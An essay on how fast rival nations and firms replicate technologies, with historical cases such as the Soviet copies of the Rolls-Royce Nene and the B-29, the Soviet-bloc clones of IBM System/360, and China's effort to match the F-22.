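Potter, like most writers, counts the two engines as independent, but Whittle's patent was public, so some of his idea could have reached Germany. If it did, the case is weaker evidence that inventions are inevitable and stronger evidence that publication helps rivals.

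### News as a head start

Many supposedly independent inventors knew something about each other's work. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, making it more durable, but Hancock apparently started after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's. Hearing that something works can be enough to persuade a government or company to pay for its own attempt, as Hiroshima persuaded Stalin. In the model, if news of the first success doubles the other teams' rate of success, the expected gap with five teams falls from 15 months to 7.5.

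Anyone trying to prove that inventions are inevitable has to exclude cases where one inventor had hints of another's work. A measure of replication lag includes them, because a rival can use whatever hints it gets. GCHQ kept secret even the fact that it had discovered public-key cryptography, which may be one reason its lead in the basic idea lasted five years.

News of other people's inventions can also make simultaneous invention look rarer. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, rather than when it granted a patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%. Some inventors presumably learned that they were too late to get a patent and stopped, which is not a reason for a military rival to stop.

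### Where building is cheap

Public science helps rivals reach the same ideas sooner, but it helps them build working systems sooner only where building is cheap. A rival who understood RSA could write a program for it. Nuclear physics was public too, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Technologies like the jet engine fall in between, because a single firm could afford to develop one if it already knew how to build aircraft.

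A later study by Potter fits this pattern. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Potter used the AI model Claude to check whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier, and found that most could not. Some ideas that seem overdue in hindsight needed something else first. If that missing piece is a published theorem, every capable rival gets it at once, but a rival may fully understand an invention and still be unable to build it if the leader controls a machine or material it requires.

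## Do technologies spread faster when they are sold than when they are classified?

The first developer of a technology can usually choose whether to sell it. Selling should help rivals replicate it sooner, because buyers can learn things from a product that journals wouldn't publish. But selling also earns money that the developer can spend on staying ahead.

### What a sale gives away

The buyer can take the product apart. A licence also lets the buyer make the product, usually from the maker's drawings and often with its engineers' help. Suppliers that have learned to make parts for the leader can sell similar parts to others, unless a contract forbids it, as ASML's contracts do. Staff can leave for a competitor. Where products from different firms have to work together, a newcomer can learn from published standards exactly what its own version must do.

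Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked executives in 130 lines of American business to rate, from 1 to 7, how well various methods worked for learning about a competitor's new technology. Classification blocks most of these methods by making it a crime to disclose the information, until a spy or a defector leaks it. The last column below adds how classification affects each method.

| Method | Score for products | Score for processes | Does classification close it? |
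|---|---|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 5.00 | 4.76 | No |
| Taking the product apart | 4.83 | 4.07 | Yes, unless a rival captures or steals one |
| Buying a licence | 4.62 | 4.58 | Yes, except for allies |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.08 | 4.02 | Mostly |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Reading patents | 4.01 | 3.88 | Yes |
| Talking to the innovator's staff | 3.64 | 3.64 | Mostly |

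Classification can't stop the method with the highest score. Publications score only in the middle, but they spread ideas fairly quickly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how fast ideas travel between firms, and finds a typical lag of 3.3 years for published science and 4.8 years for technology.

Taking a product apart reveals more about the product than about how to make it, and firms plan accordingly. The economist Edwin Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports how seven large American chemical firms expected to exploit new technology abroad in its first five years. They planned to rely on exports in 83% of projects for entirely new processes, but in only 4% of projects for entirely new products, where they mostly planned to manufacture abroad or sell licences. The firms preferred to keep a process at home and export the goods because they would find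 it hard to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying the process.

People can still carry process knowledge out of a firm. In 43 of the 130 lines of business, hiring the innovator's researchers was the best way to learn about a new process, with an average score of 5.1. Engineers can also share knowledge without changing jobs. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) found at least one industry where engineers almost always agreed to share their firm's know-how with colleagues at competing firms.

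A firm that guards its methods but still sells the product may attract more copying. In a study described by Purdue University, firms that relied more on trade secrets faced more intense reverse engineering, because rivals who couldn't learn in other ways studied the product instead. Classification avoids this problem only if it also keeps the product away from rivals.

### How fast firms copy each other

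In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14. The cost included everything from research to starting production and marketing. The time ran from the start of the imitator's research until its version went on sale.

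On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long, but both varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the time the innovator had taken or more time than the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had know-how from related work that rivals couldn't easily get. Patents often gave little protection, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

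These times run from when the imitator starts work, which may be before or after the original goes on sale, so they are not replication lags. Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) helps estimate when imitators start. Using data from 100 American firms, it found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

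Suppose a firm takes five years to launch a product after deciding to develop it, and a competitor needs 70% as long, or 3.5 years. If the competitor starts at the launch, it will be 3.5 years behind. If it hears of the decision after 18 months and starts at once, it will finish at the same time as the innovator. Few competitors would do that well, since they have no product to study before the launch. Still, hiding a project may protect a lead as much as hiding the product does. News of a project helps only a rival that acts on it, and Stalin was slow to act on news of the atomic bomb project.

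Levin and colleagues also asked how long a competitor would need to copy a major new product well enough to affect the market. For unpatented products, the typical answer was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines of business, and more than five years or never in only three. Guided missiles, the closest thing in the survey to a strategic weapon, were among the few products that were very expensive to copy with or without a patent. Levin and colleagues attributed this expense to the missiles' complexity.

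Firms had put all 48 products in Mansfield's sample on the market. The studies therefore show how fast technologies spread when firms sell them, but not how much longer imitators would have taken if the technologies had been kept secret.

### Fifty-five jet engines

After the Second World War, Britain led the world in jet engines and badly needed money. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* recounts that in spring 1946 the Soviet Union unexpectedly ordered Rolls-Royce Nene and Derwent engines. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin warned that Soviet copies might follow in three to five years. The Air Ministry was less worried, because Rolls-Royce was confident of keeping "several steps ahead" of any country that bought its engines. Prime Minister Clement Attlee approved the sale.

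According to Hansard (1948), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the British and Soviet sides signed contracts in August 1946 and March 1947, and the last of 55 jet engines arrived by January 1948. Hansard (1951) lists 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents. FlightGlobal reports that the Soviet Union had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with a Nene engine by July 1948. By October 1949, the MiG-15 had reached Soviet squadrons, and a factory was producing an almost exact copy of the Nene.

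British officials estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 and that the sale cut this lead by about two years. The Conservative ministers who gave Parliament these figures had some reason to make a Labour government's sale look damaging. Even so, two years is a modest loss for a sale that critics were calling a blunder of the first order.

Copying the engines was hard even with originals to work from. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (2020), an aviation enthusiast's history, describes the problems with the Soviet copy of the Derwent. Soviet factories did not have Nimonic 80, the British alloy that kept its shape at high temperatures, and turbine blades made from their substitute stretched in use. The factories rejected more than 30% of the blade castings. The copy had 11% less thrust than the original and rarely ran for the promised 100 hours between overhauls. But with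 practice, the factories cut the labour needed to build one engine from 20,000 hours to 4,700 by March 1949.

Rolls-Royce stayed ahead for a while with a more advanced engine, the Avon. But by 1950 the Soviet air force had hundreds of MiG-15s, and only one American fighter, the F-86, could match the MiG-15 over Korea. A leader may keep its technical lead and still lose much of its military advantage if the older technology it sold is good enough.

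In May 1954 the Soviet Union displayed large bombers whose engines appeared to be far more powerful than Britain's Avon. Britain had never sold the Soviets anything similar, and Smithsonian magazine concludes that Soviet engineers hadn't needed Western engines. But by then they had been studying, copying and improving British engines for seven years, so the earlier sale may have helped here too.

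### Drones from commercial parts

An American Predator drone first fired missiles in combat in October 2001. For years afterwards, the United States sold armed drones to very few countries, partly because it had agreed with other governments to limit exports of missiles and large drones. China, which was not part of that agreement, sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, among others. Buying the drones did not give these countries the ability to build them.

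Turkey tried to buy armed drones from the United States, failed, and built its own, using parts bought on the open market while Turkish firms learned to make them. The TB2, made by the Turkish firm Baykar, first fired missiles in tests in December 2015, about 14 years after the Predator's first strike. It was smaller than the Predator and at first had no satellite link, so it had to stay within radio range. Its engine came from an Austrian maker of light-aircraft engines and its camera from a Canadian firm. Canada suspended exports of the camera in 2020, after Azerbaijan used TB2s against Armenian forces, and Baykar switched to a Turkish one.

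Iran has also relied on commercial parts. Investigators who took apart Iranian Shahed attack drones in Ukraine found many electronic components from Western firms. Russia bought these drones and then, with Iranian help, set up a factory to make them.

Turkey's fourteen-year lag was long for a technology that needed no rare material, but Turkey spent part of that time flying Israeli drones and trying to buy American ones. Small drones made from commercial parts have spread much further than large, stealthy ones that fly at high altitude, partly because the parts for small drones are on the market and partly because the large drones are much harder to design.

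### When customers pay for the next generation

Supporters of selling argue that customers pay for the next generation of the technology and give the leader practice in production. A leader that keeps its technology secret can rely only on its own government for both. If the leader learns faster from its sales than its rivals learn from its products, selling will lengthen its lead.

Britain had hopes of this kind for the Comet, which began the world's first jet airline service in May 1952. No American jet airliner was expected to carry passengers before 1957. The United States objected to exports of a newer model with Avon engines, fearing that Soviet agents would obtain one. Britain offered safeguards that would let airlines use the engine without learning much about it. For example, British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for the first 18 months. An American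 negotiator privately admitted that the US aircraft industry was pressing for restrictions, which would give it time to catch up.

Then metal fatigue destroyed several Comets in flight, and Britain lost its lead during the years it took to solve the problem. The Comet's history therefore doesn't show whether exports would have lengthened the lead. Licensing the Nene to an ally may have done Britain's engine makers more lasting harm than the sale to the Soviet Union. The American firm Pratt & Whitney made the engine under licence from 1947 and later designed a more powerful one of its own for the B-52 bomber. A civil version of that engine powered the first Boeing 707s. The US Air Force, rather than the airlines, paid for much of Pratt & Whitney's progress.

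Civil jet engines have since become a better example of a market that protects its leaders. For decades, GE, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and GE's French partner Safran have made nearly all the engines on large Western airliners. CFM, the joint venture between GE and Safran, has built more than 30,000 engines in one family. An airliner's engine may run for well over 10,000 hours before a major overhaul, and the makers learn which parts wear out and why by servicing thousands of engines. But a leader can run out of money before a new engine earns any. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 over the cost of developing one for airliners, and the British government had to rescue it.

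China had plenty of chances to learn from Western and Russian aircraft makers. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (Lewis, 2014) describes how Western firms with factories in China taught workers there to meet the firms' standards for welding and precision. Russia agreed to let China assemble 200 Su-27 fighters from kits. About halfway through, China unveiled a fighter that looked exactly the same, and Russia cancelled the licence. Yet China still struggled to build modern jet engines. By the early 2020s it had fighters with Chinese engines, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM.

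China did not match the civil engines first, even though any airline can buy them, which suggests that selling is not the main thing that spreads a technology. One reason is that civil engines have to last longer and burn less fuel. Another is that Chinese buyers, as with chipmaking machines, had little reason to want a worse engine while they could import a better one. Sales can therefore lengthen a lag by weakening the rival's motive to replicate, even if the leader learns nothing from them. The history of civil engines fits the argument that customers' payments fund a longer lead, but it doesn't show how much of the lead they funded.

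### Why secret and commercial lags are hard to compare

Comparing the average lag for classified technologies with the average for commercial ones would be misleading, because governments and firms don't choose at random what to keep secret.

A British minister said the Nene had come off the secret list because it had "reached the stage of development which justified that step" (Hansard, 1948). Governments tend to release what they think they can safely share, often when something better is on the way. If rivals are already close by then, the lag will be short even without a sale. Governments also classify technologies they expect rivals to find hard to match, which would have long lags even without secrecy. Both practices make classification look more effective than it is.

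Other choices bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Governments classify the most dangerous technologies, which attract the most determined rivals, as the atomic bomb did. Firms may never launch the products that would be easiest to copy. In Mansfield's 1981 study, firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented products, most of them drugs, without patent protection. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

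Lags are also hard to measure because public dates can differ from the true ones. Suppose a leader secretly demonstrates a technology in 2000 and reveals it in 2008, while a rival secretly matches it in 2005 and reveals that in 2009. The true lag is five years, but the lag between the public dates is one. Until GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key cryptography in 1997, the public record showed no British lead. Some secret programmes may never appear in the record.

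People often count commercial lags from the day a product goes on sale, which makes them look shorter. The Nene engine first ran in 1944, so the Soviet lag in copying it was four to five years from the first working engine but only about two from the first delivery. The transistor, a well-known example of rapid spread through Bell Labs' licensing, also seems to have spread faster if the count starts with the licences in 1952 rather than the first working transistor in 1947.

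A fairer test would follow one technology and one rival before and after a sale. The Nene comes closest, because the Soviet Union was already trying to build its own jet engines when it bought the Nene. If the British estimate is right, the sale saved Soviet engineers about two years out of five. The Soviet Union had engine designers, metallurgists and large aircraft factories, and a buyer without these would probably have gained much less.

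## What does a rival gain from getting hold of the thing itself?

The Soviet Union bought British jet engines, and it got the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War for free when American crews made emergency landings near Vladivostok. The time a rival saves by having an artifact depends more on what the artifact is than on how the rival got it.

A physical product shows which design works, but the rival has to make copies with its own materials and tools. A design document can include details that can't be measured on a finished product, such as how much a part may vary, but someone has to interpret it, and it may leave out what its author took for granted. A rival with a suitable machine can simply run software. Rivals often get a mixture. The captured bombers, for instance, had manuals on board.

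### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The B-29 was a long-range bomber with pressurised cabins and remotely controlled guns. The programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union had concentrated on smaller aircraft during the war and had no comparable bomber. It asked for B-29s as wartime aid, but the United States refused. From July 1944, three B-29s landed intact on Soviet territory and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union interned the crews because they had been bombing Japan, with which it was not yet at war. It later released the crews but kept the aircraft.

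Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes how the Soviets copied the B-29. In June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy and cancelled a bomber that the designer Andrei Tupolev was already developing. Tupolev's teams took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and left the third flying. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen used this work to make 40,000 drawings. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

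The Soviet copy of the B-29 could not be exact. The original's aluminium skin was normally a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, and Soviet plants couldn't make sheet to that measure. Engineers had to work out how strong each part needed to be and choose a slightly thicker or thinner metric sheet, without making the aircraft too heavy. They kept its weight within 1% of the target. They also had to find out what the American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were made of. The engine was Soviet, developed from American engines that Soviet factories had built under licence. Soviet industry couldn't make the huge tyres, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

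The B-29 had first flown in September 1942, so the replication lag was four years and eight months, of which just under two years came after Stalin's order. Boeing, the B-29's maker, had taken only slightly longer to get from the order for its prototypes to a first flight, but that comparison understates the time copying saved. The first Tu-4 came off a production line, a stage Boeing reached only in 1943, and Soviet industry started from further behind. A better comparison would be with Tupolev's own bomber. Tupolev thought it could outdo the B-29, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, and nobody knows when it would have been ready.

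Stalin's insistence on an exact copy was partly sensible, because changing one part forces changes to others, and each change would have required engineers to solve again a problem that Boeing had already solved. But Tupolev's team feared the secret police so much that they copied even pointless details, such as a repair patch on the fuselage.

The Tu-4 was soon out of date. It could reach New York only on a one-way flight, and the American B-47, a much faster jet bomber, first flew just seven months after it did. The lessons Soviet industry learned from building it lasted longer. During the war, Soviet factories had used largely unskilled workers to build simple aircraft in huge numbers. The Tu-4 involved more than 900 factories and institutes, many of them making things that nobody in the country had made before. Tupolev had each ministry name an official responsible for late or faulty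 deliveries, and Sergei Korolev later ran the Soviet space programme in the same way.

### The System/360 and the ES computers

In April 1964 the American company IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A customer who outgrew a small model could move to a larger one without rewriting their programs. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) reports that IBM had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet Union tried to build its own family of this kind, the Ural-10 series, but probably made fewer than 1,000 machines. These were hard to program and poorly suited to keeping records, which was what most Western customers wanted computers for.

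The Soviet government decided to clone IBM's computers and persuaded five East European countries to help. The clones became known as ES (from the Russian for "Unified System") or Ryad.

| IBM original | Available from | Soviet-bloc counterpart | In production from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 Model 30 | 1965 | ES-1020 | 1972 | About 7 years |
| System/360 Model 50 | 1965 | ES-1040 (East German) | By early 1974 | 8 to 9 years |
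| System/370, the next family | 1970–71 | Second ES family | About 1979 for most models | 8 to 9 years |

Indecision accounts for some of the lag. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior official had leaked the plan to imitate System/360 about ten years earlier, whereas the official history dated the decision to December 1969. In the meantime, some officials favoured British or German designs. But engineers finished a pilot project based on System/360 in the summer of 1967, so they weren't simply waiting for a decision.

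Manufacturing was a bigger obstacle. When the project began, Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing chips or the layered boards that connect them. CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged that secretly acquired IBM machines had probably helped the Soviets reach a prototype sooner, but had not made it easier to move from the laboratory to mass production. A Soviet planning official had spoken of making 12,000 to 15,000 of these modern computers between 1971 and 1975, but the CIA expected only a few hundred to be made in 1975. At the official exchange rate, an ES-1030 cost about $1.2 million, roughly five times the price of the IBM model it resembled.

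The Soviets had the same problem when they copied chips. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the first circuit diagrams for one Soviet series were identical to those of the American firm Texas Instruments. But Soviet factories had trouble making the chips, and engineers had to add a transistor to match the American chips' speed.

IBM's technical documents, many of them openly available, helped the ES developers more than its hardware did. But Western writing could also mislead them. Articles had praised circuit boards with many layers, and the large ES-1050 used boards with 12. American designers typically stopped at four for boards of that kind because they had found that each extra layer meant more faulty boards. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the enthusiastic articles but didn't know about the later disappointment.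 Some ES-1050s barely worked at all for long periods after they were installed.

### Why the software carried over

A program is a series of instructions, such as "add these two numbers". Each type of computer can carry out a fixed list of instructions, called its instruction set. Machines with different circuits can share the same instruction set, and IBM relied on this to make its small and large models compatible. A rival could likewise use whatever circuits it was able to make, as long as they carried out IBM's instructions.

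*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), which Goodman co-wrote, called the ES family "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication", because the clones did the same job without copying IBM's parts or manufacturing methods. This duplication let the Soviet bloc use software that had taken IBM and its customers several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years to produce. The United States had no practical way to withhold the software, because IBM had thousands of customers around the world, and some communist countries had legally bought IBM machines and could take part in its main users' group.

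The less a piece of software was tied to IBM's circuits, the more easily it carried over. Microcode, the lowest level, breaks each instruction into steps for particular circuits. The Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so IBM's microcode was practically useless and the developers had to write their own. Operating systems, which manage a computer's memory and other resources, carried over much better. An ES-1040 ran one of IBM's unchanged, though Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the ES-1020, a less faithful copy of IBM's design. Programs written in general-purpose languages such as FORTRAN were the easiest to move.

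Yet adapting the operating systems took the Soviet bloc about as long as it had taken IBM to write them. The CIA blamed many small differences in hardware, inexperience in testing large programs, and the low morale of young programmers who had to translate someone else's work. The main gain was therefore access to all the programs that others had already written for IBM machines. These were hard to use fully because most ES installations had too little memory and too few people who could adapt the programs.

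### What it costs to follow by copying

The ES developers could keep using IBM's software only if their machines continued to work like IBM's. When IBM popularised virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the computer physically has, Soviet or East German engineers could have added their own version to their existing models. But those models could not then have run IBM's new operating systems, so the developers waited and adopted IBM's version in the second ES family.

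Each copy also made it harder to move away from IBM's designs, since the Soviet bloc had by then trained people and written programs for IBM-style machines. The CIA estimated that the bloc was about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a gap of 15 years or more. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into microcode that it kept to itself, so staying compatible would increasingly require spying on IBM.

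Copying the B-29 had no such effect. Tupolev's next important bomber, the jet-powered Tu-16, did not have to share parts or programs with any Boeing product. It first flew in April 1952, a little over four years after the B-47, so the Soviets lagged slightly less with a bomber they designed themselves than with the one they copied. The need for compatibility, rather than copying itself, seems to tie a follower to the leader's past designs.

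### What an artifact saves

A rival with an artifact knows what works and can skip much of the design, but it still has to build up its own production, and it can't learn from the artifact how to design the next generation. A CIA estimate from 1985 is consistent with this. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that the agency judged stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by as much as five years for projects at an early stage, but by no more than two for well-advanced ones. Late in a project, fewer questions remain that an artifact could help resolve. These figures are upper limits, and they cover research and development rather than mass production.

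Software is a partial exception, because sometimes a rival only needs to run it. A ministry that wanted IBM's payroll program needed only the program and a compatible computer, and the same may be true of stolen or released AI weights. But the rival still has to get the computer, and may learn little from a working program about how to write a better one. The CIA found that Soviet programmers had made no significant improvements to IBM's operating systems, partly because they didn't fully understand why IBM had built them as it did.

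### Did copying harm Soviet computing?

Some historians think the decision to copy did more harm than good. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) argues that the Soviet government crippled a branch of its science in 1967 when it switched from original research to copying foreign designs. Some of its best engineers had to abandon their work, and further progress depended on what the West did. Cappiello quotes Mikhail Sulim, who had overseen Soviet computer makers: "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

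The early record partly supports this view. The first Soviet electronic computer to store its own programs was working in 1951, two years after the first British one. The BESM-6, a Soviet design that passed its official tests in 1967, had a processor about as fast as that of an American machine from 1963. That four-year lag was much shorter than the seven-year lag of the first ES computers.

But Soviet factories built only about 150 BESM-6s in 12 years, and the machines were held back by slow memory and unreliable attachments such as printers. Soviet engineers were best at designing fast processors and found it much harder to produce thousands of complete systems with usable software. Abandoning IBM's design would not have solved that. Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, a memoir by the engineer V. K. Levin, says that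 nobody in the country was then seriously trying to write comparable system software. Levin had a decision to defend, since his design bureau ran the pilot project, but Goodman describes Soviet software before the clones just as bleakly.

The Soviet Union was already falling further behind before the copying began. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, use declassified archives to show that Soviet leaders acknowledged this in 1967, along with the failure of their earlier measures. However, Bodrova and Kalinov fault the government for ignoring other options that leading scientists proposed. Some original work also continued, since the ES project used only part of the country's known capacity for making computers. Much of the rest went to secret military machines, which makes it hard to judge how much talent the clones diverted.

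Goodman points out that Japanese firms also adopted IBM's architecture, and did so more successfully than anyone else. They had strong electronics factories and customers who could go elsewhere, so copying the design left them competing with IBM instead of trailing it by seven years. But they still depended on IBM, because a company that sells IBM-compatible computers needs to know what IBM will do next. In 1982 the FBI caught Hitachi employees trying to buy IBM's secrets. Copying probably made Soviet computing more dependent on IBM too, but weak manufacturing and software explain more of the lag.

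## Why do some rivals fail to match complex systems they understand?

Chinese aircraft designers have had at least as much to copy from as the Soviet engineers who cloned IBM's computers. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), China was still struggling to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. The paper argues that systems integration has become so difficult that a rival can know a great deal about a weapon and still be unable to reproduce it.

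### How the parts of a fighter constrain one another

A stealth fighter has to be hard for radar to detect, so designers angle its surfaces to deflect radar waves and put the weapons inside the body. Making room for the weapons makes the aircraft bigger and heavier, so it needs more powerful engines. Those engines need more air and fuel and give off more heat, so the designers have to enlarge the air intakes without exposing the engines' spinning blades to radar, find room for the extra fuel and hide the heat from infrared sensors. The aircraft's own radar and computers need electricity and cooling, which also depend on the engines. Each change in weight or shape alters how the aircraft flies, so programmers have to adjust the flight-control software and test it again.

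Software also limits which aircraft shapes are possible. The flat, angled surfaces of Lockheed's F-117 deflected radar well but were so unaerodynamic that Kelly Johnson, the company's most celebrated designer, thought it would never fly. It flew because a computer constantly corrected the controls. Without that computer's software, the plane "could not even taxi straight", and the software drew on more than 20 years of work by dozens of people.

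A rival with the wreck could measure the surfaces but would still need its own software to fly a copy. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli suggest that weak software may be why China's J-20 stealth fighter has canards, small wings in front of the main ones. Canards make an aircraft easier to control but, in their view, also easier to detect from the front. If they are right, China gave up some of the J-20's stealth to compensate for its software.

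Parts that work separately can also fail together. In an interview with the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady, Mauro Gilli gives the example of a perfect metal component that corrodes because it is next to a different metal. When Lockheed's engineers added radar-absorbing material to the U-2 spy plane, the material made the aircraft fly worse, and a pilot died in testing. A mistake as small as three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch (about 3 mm) can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

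### Why copying may have become harder

Gilli and Gilli's conclusion, that the most advanced weapons are harder to copy than they were a century ago, rests on four premises:

1. The complexity of weapons has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century.
2. A rival therefore needs a much larger and more specialised industrial base before it can make use of foreign know-how.
3. More of the know-how is tacit, and it belongs to whole organisations rather than to individuals.
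4. These changes outweigh the help that imitators get from spying, global trade and better communications.

Combat aircraft have grown more complex in both their parts and their software. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the newer F-35 had 5.6 million. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, programmers would have to find about six defects in the F-4's software and about 10,000 in the F-22's.

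The number of possible conflicts between parts grows faster than the number of parts. With n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts make 45 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. Most pairs never affect each other, and engineers can reduce conflicts by dividing a machine into sections that connect at only a few agreed points. But Gilli and Gilli cite research suggesting that modern fighters are very hard to divide this way.

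Part counts are a crude measure of complexity, though. The B-29, which Tupolev's teams copied in under two years, had about 105,000 parts, more than Gilli and Gilli's figures suggest even for the 1950s, so people evidently count parts differently. How precisely the parts have to fit and how strongly they affect one another probably matter more.

The premise about industry also has good historical support. During the First World War, the car maker Rolls-Royce was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Japan in the 1980s and 1990s led the world in much of high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. Another of Gilli and Gilli's examples is less convincing, because the Soviet Union lacked a material input more than an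 organisation. Its spies found out how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them, so it bought suitable machines from a Japanese company in the early 1980s.

Civilian industry may help more than Gilli and Gilli allow. *Guns and butter*, a 2025 study of how knowledge moves between civilian and military research, finds that the American defence sector draws on civilian technology better than China's does, and projects that this advantage will last if current trends continue. The ability to use civilian know-how would then be one of the differences between the leader and the follower.

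Some know-how is spread across an organisation. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 project could describe only a small part of it. Restarting production can be expensive even for the country that developed the system. The United States stopped making F-22s in 2011, and in 2017 an Air Force study put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion, about a quarter of the cost of buying 194 aircraft. Some of that money would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers, so the figure doesn't measure lost knowledge alone.

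### The Dreadnought and the F-22

To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compare China's attempt to match the F-22 with Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship of 1906. Dreadnought had turbines and an all-big-gun armament, and it matched the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships. Its navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had resisted more capable battleships because of their cost and had obstructed German research on turbines. Even so, by Gilli and Gilli's account, Germany had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German shells hit about as often as British ones (2.3% compared with 2.45%).

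China seemed to have much better prospects than Germany. Its economy grew by about 3,100% and its military spending about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, whereas Germany's economy grew by 88% and its defence spending doubled between 1890 and 1916. The German navy also ignored much of what it learned about British designs, while China had the stolen files, engines bought from abroad and Russian instructors. If spying and globalisation had made copying easier, China should have been faster. But Gilli and Gilli judged that after 20 years the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22 in stealth and engines, and probably in software.

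Germany's three to five years run from Dreadnought's appearance, while China's 20 years run from the start of its own programme in the late 1990s, before the F-22 was in service. A fairer comparison would count both from the year the leader's weapon entered service. It would also apply the same standard to engines, because Germany's first dreadnoughts still had old-fashioned piston engines.

| | Germany after Dreadnought (1906) | China after the F-22 (2005) |
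|---|---|---|
| First broadly similar weapon in service | Nassau class, 1909: 3 years | J-20, 2017: 12 years |
| In service with the new type of engine | Kaiser class, 1912: 6 years | Not clearly achieved by December 2026: about 21 years or more |

By either measure China took at least three times as long, so the finding still holds. But the leader also took longer to build the more complex system. Britain had Dreadnought in service about two years after choosing its design, whereas the F-22 took about 20 years from the start of the project. Complexity slows leaders as well as rivals, so some of China's longer lag reflects how long any modern fighter takes.

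Still, China seems to have saved little by copying. The J-20 took about as long as the F-22 to go from the start of the project to service. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates that each J-20 cost $100–120 million, 16–30% less than an F-22.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the two followers differed as much as the two weapons did. Germany was new to building battleships, but it had excellent steel and chemical industries. Six inches of armour from the German firm Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. China in the late 1990s had produced only fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a more complex weapon from that of a weaker starting point.

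### Objections and replies

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the article in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal, *International Security*. The article had quoted Horowitz as one of the scholars who think particular military technologies are not very difficult to copy.

Another critic, the political scientist Robert Farley, wrote in *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the argument could overturn the common belief that the advantage of moving first in military technology is shrinking. But he objected that although China trailed the United States in stealth, it was ahead of everyone else.

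Gilli and Gilli replied that a second-best stealth aircraft may be of little use, because it competes directly with the enemy's sensors and a tiny defect can give it away. They also pointed out that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the underlying theory in 1962, yet in 2019 no country but the United States had a fighter like the F-22. Their reply is good on combat but less convincing as an explanation of the lag, since every country could read the same theory and China got much further with it than most.

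Mauro Gilli told Gady that some skills take a long time to learn, however much a country wants them. He was answering the objection he heard most often, that a state will succeed if it wants to badly enough. China, for example, had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, but its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

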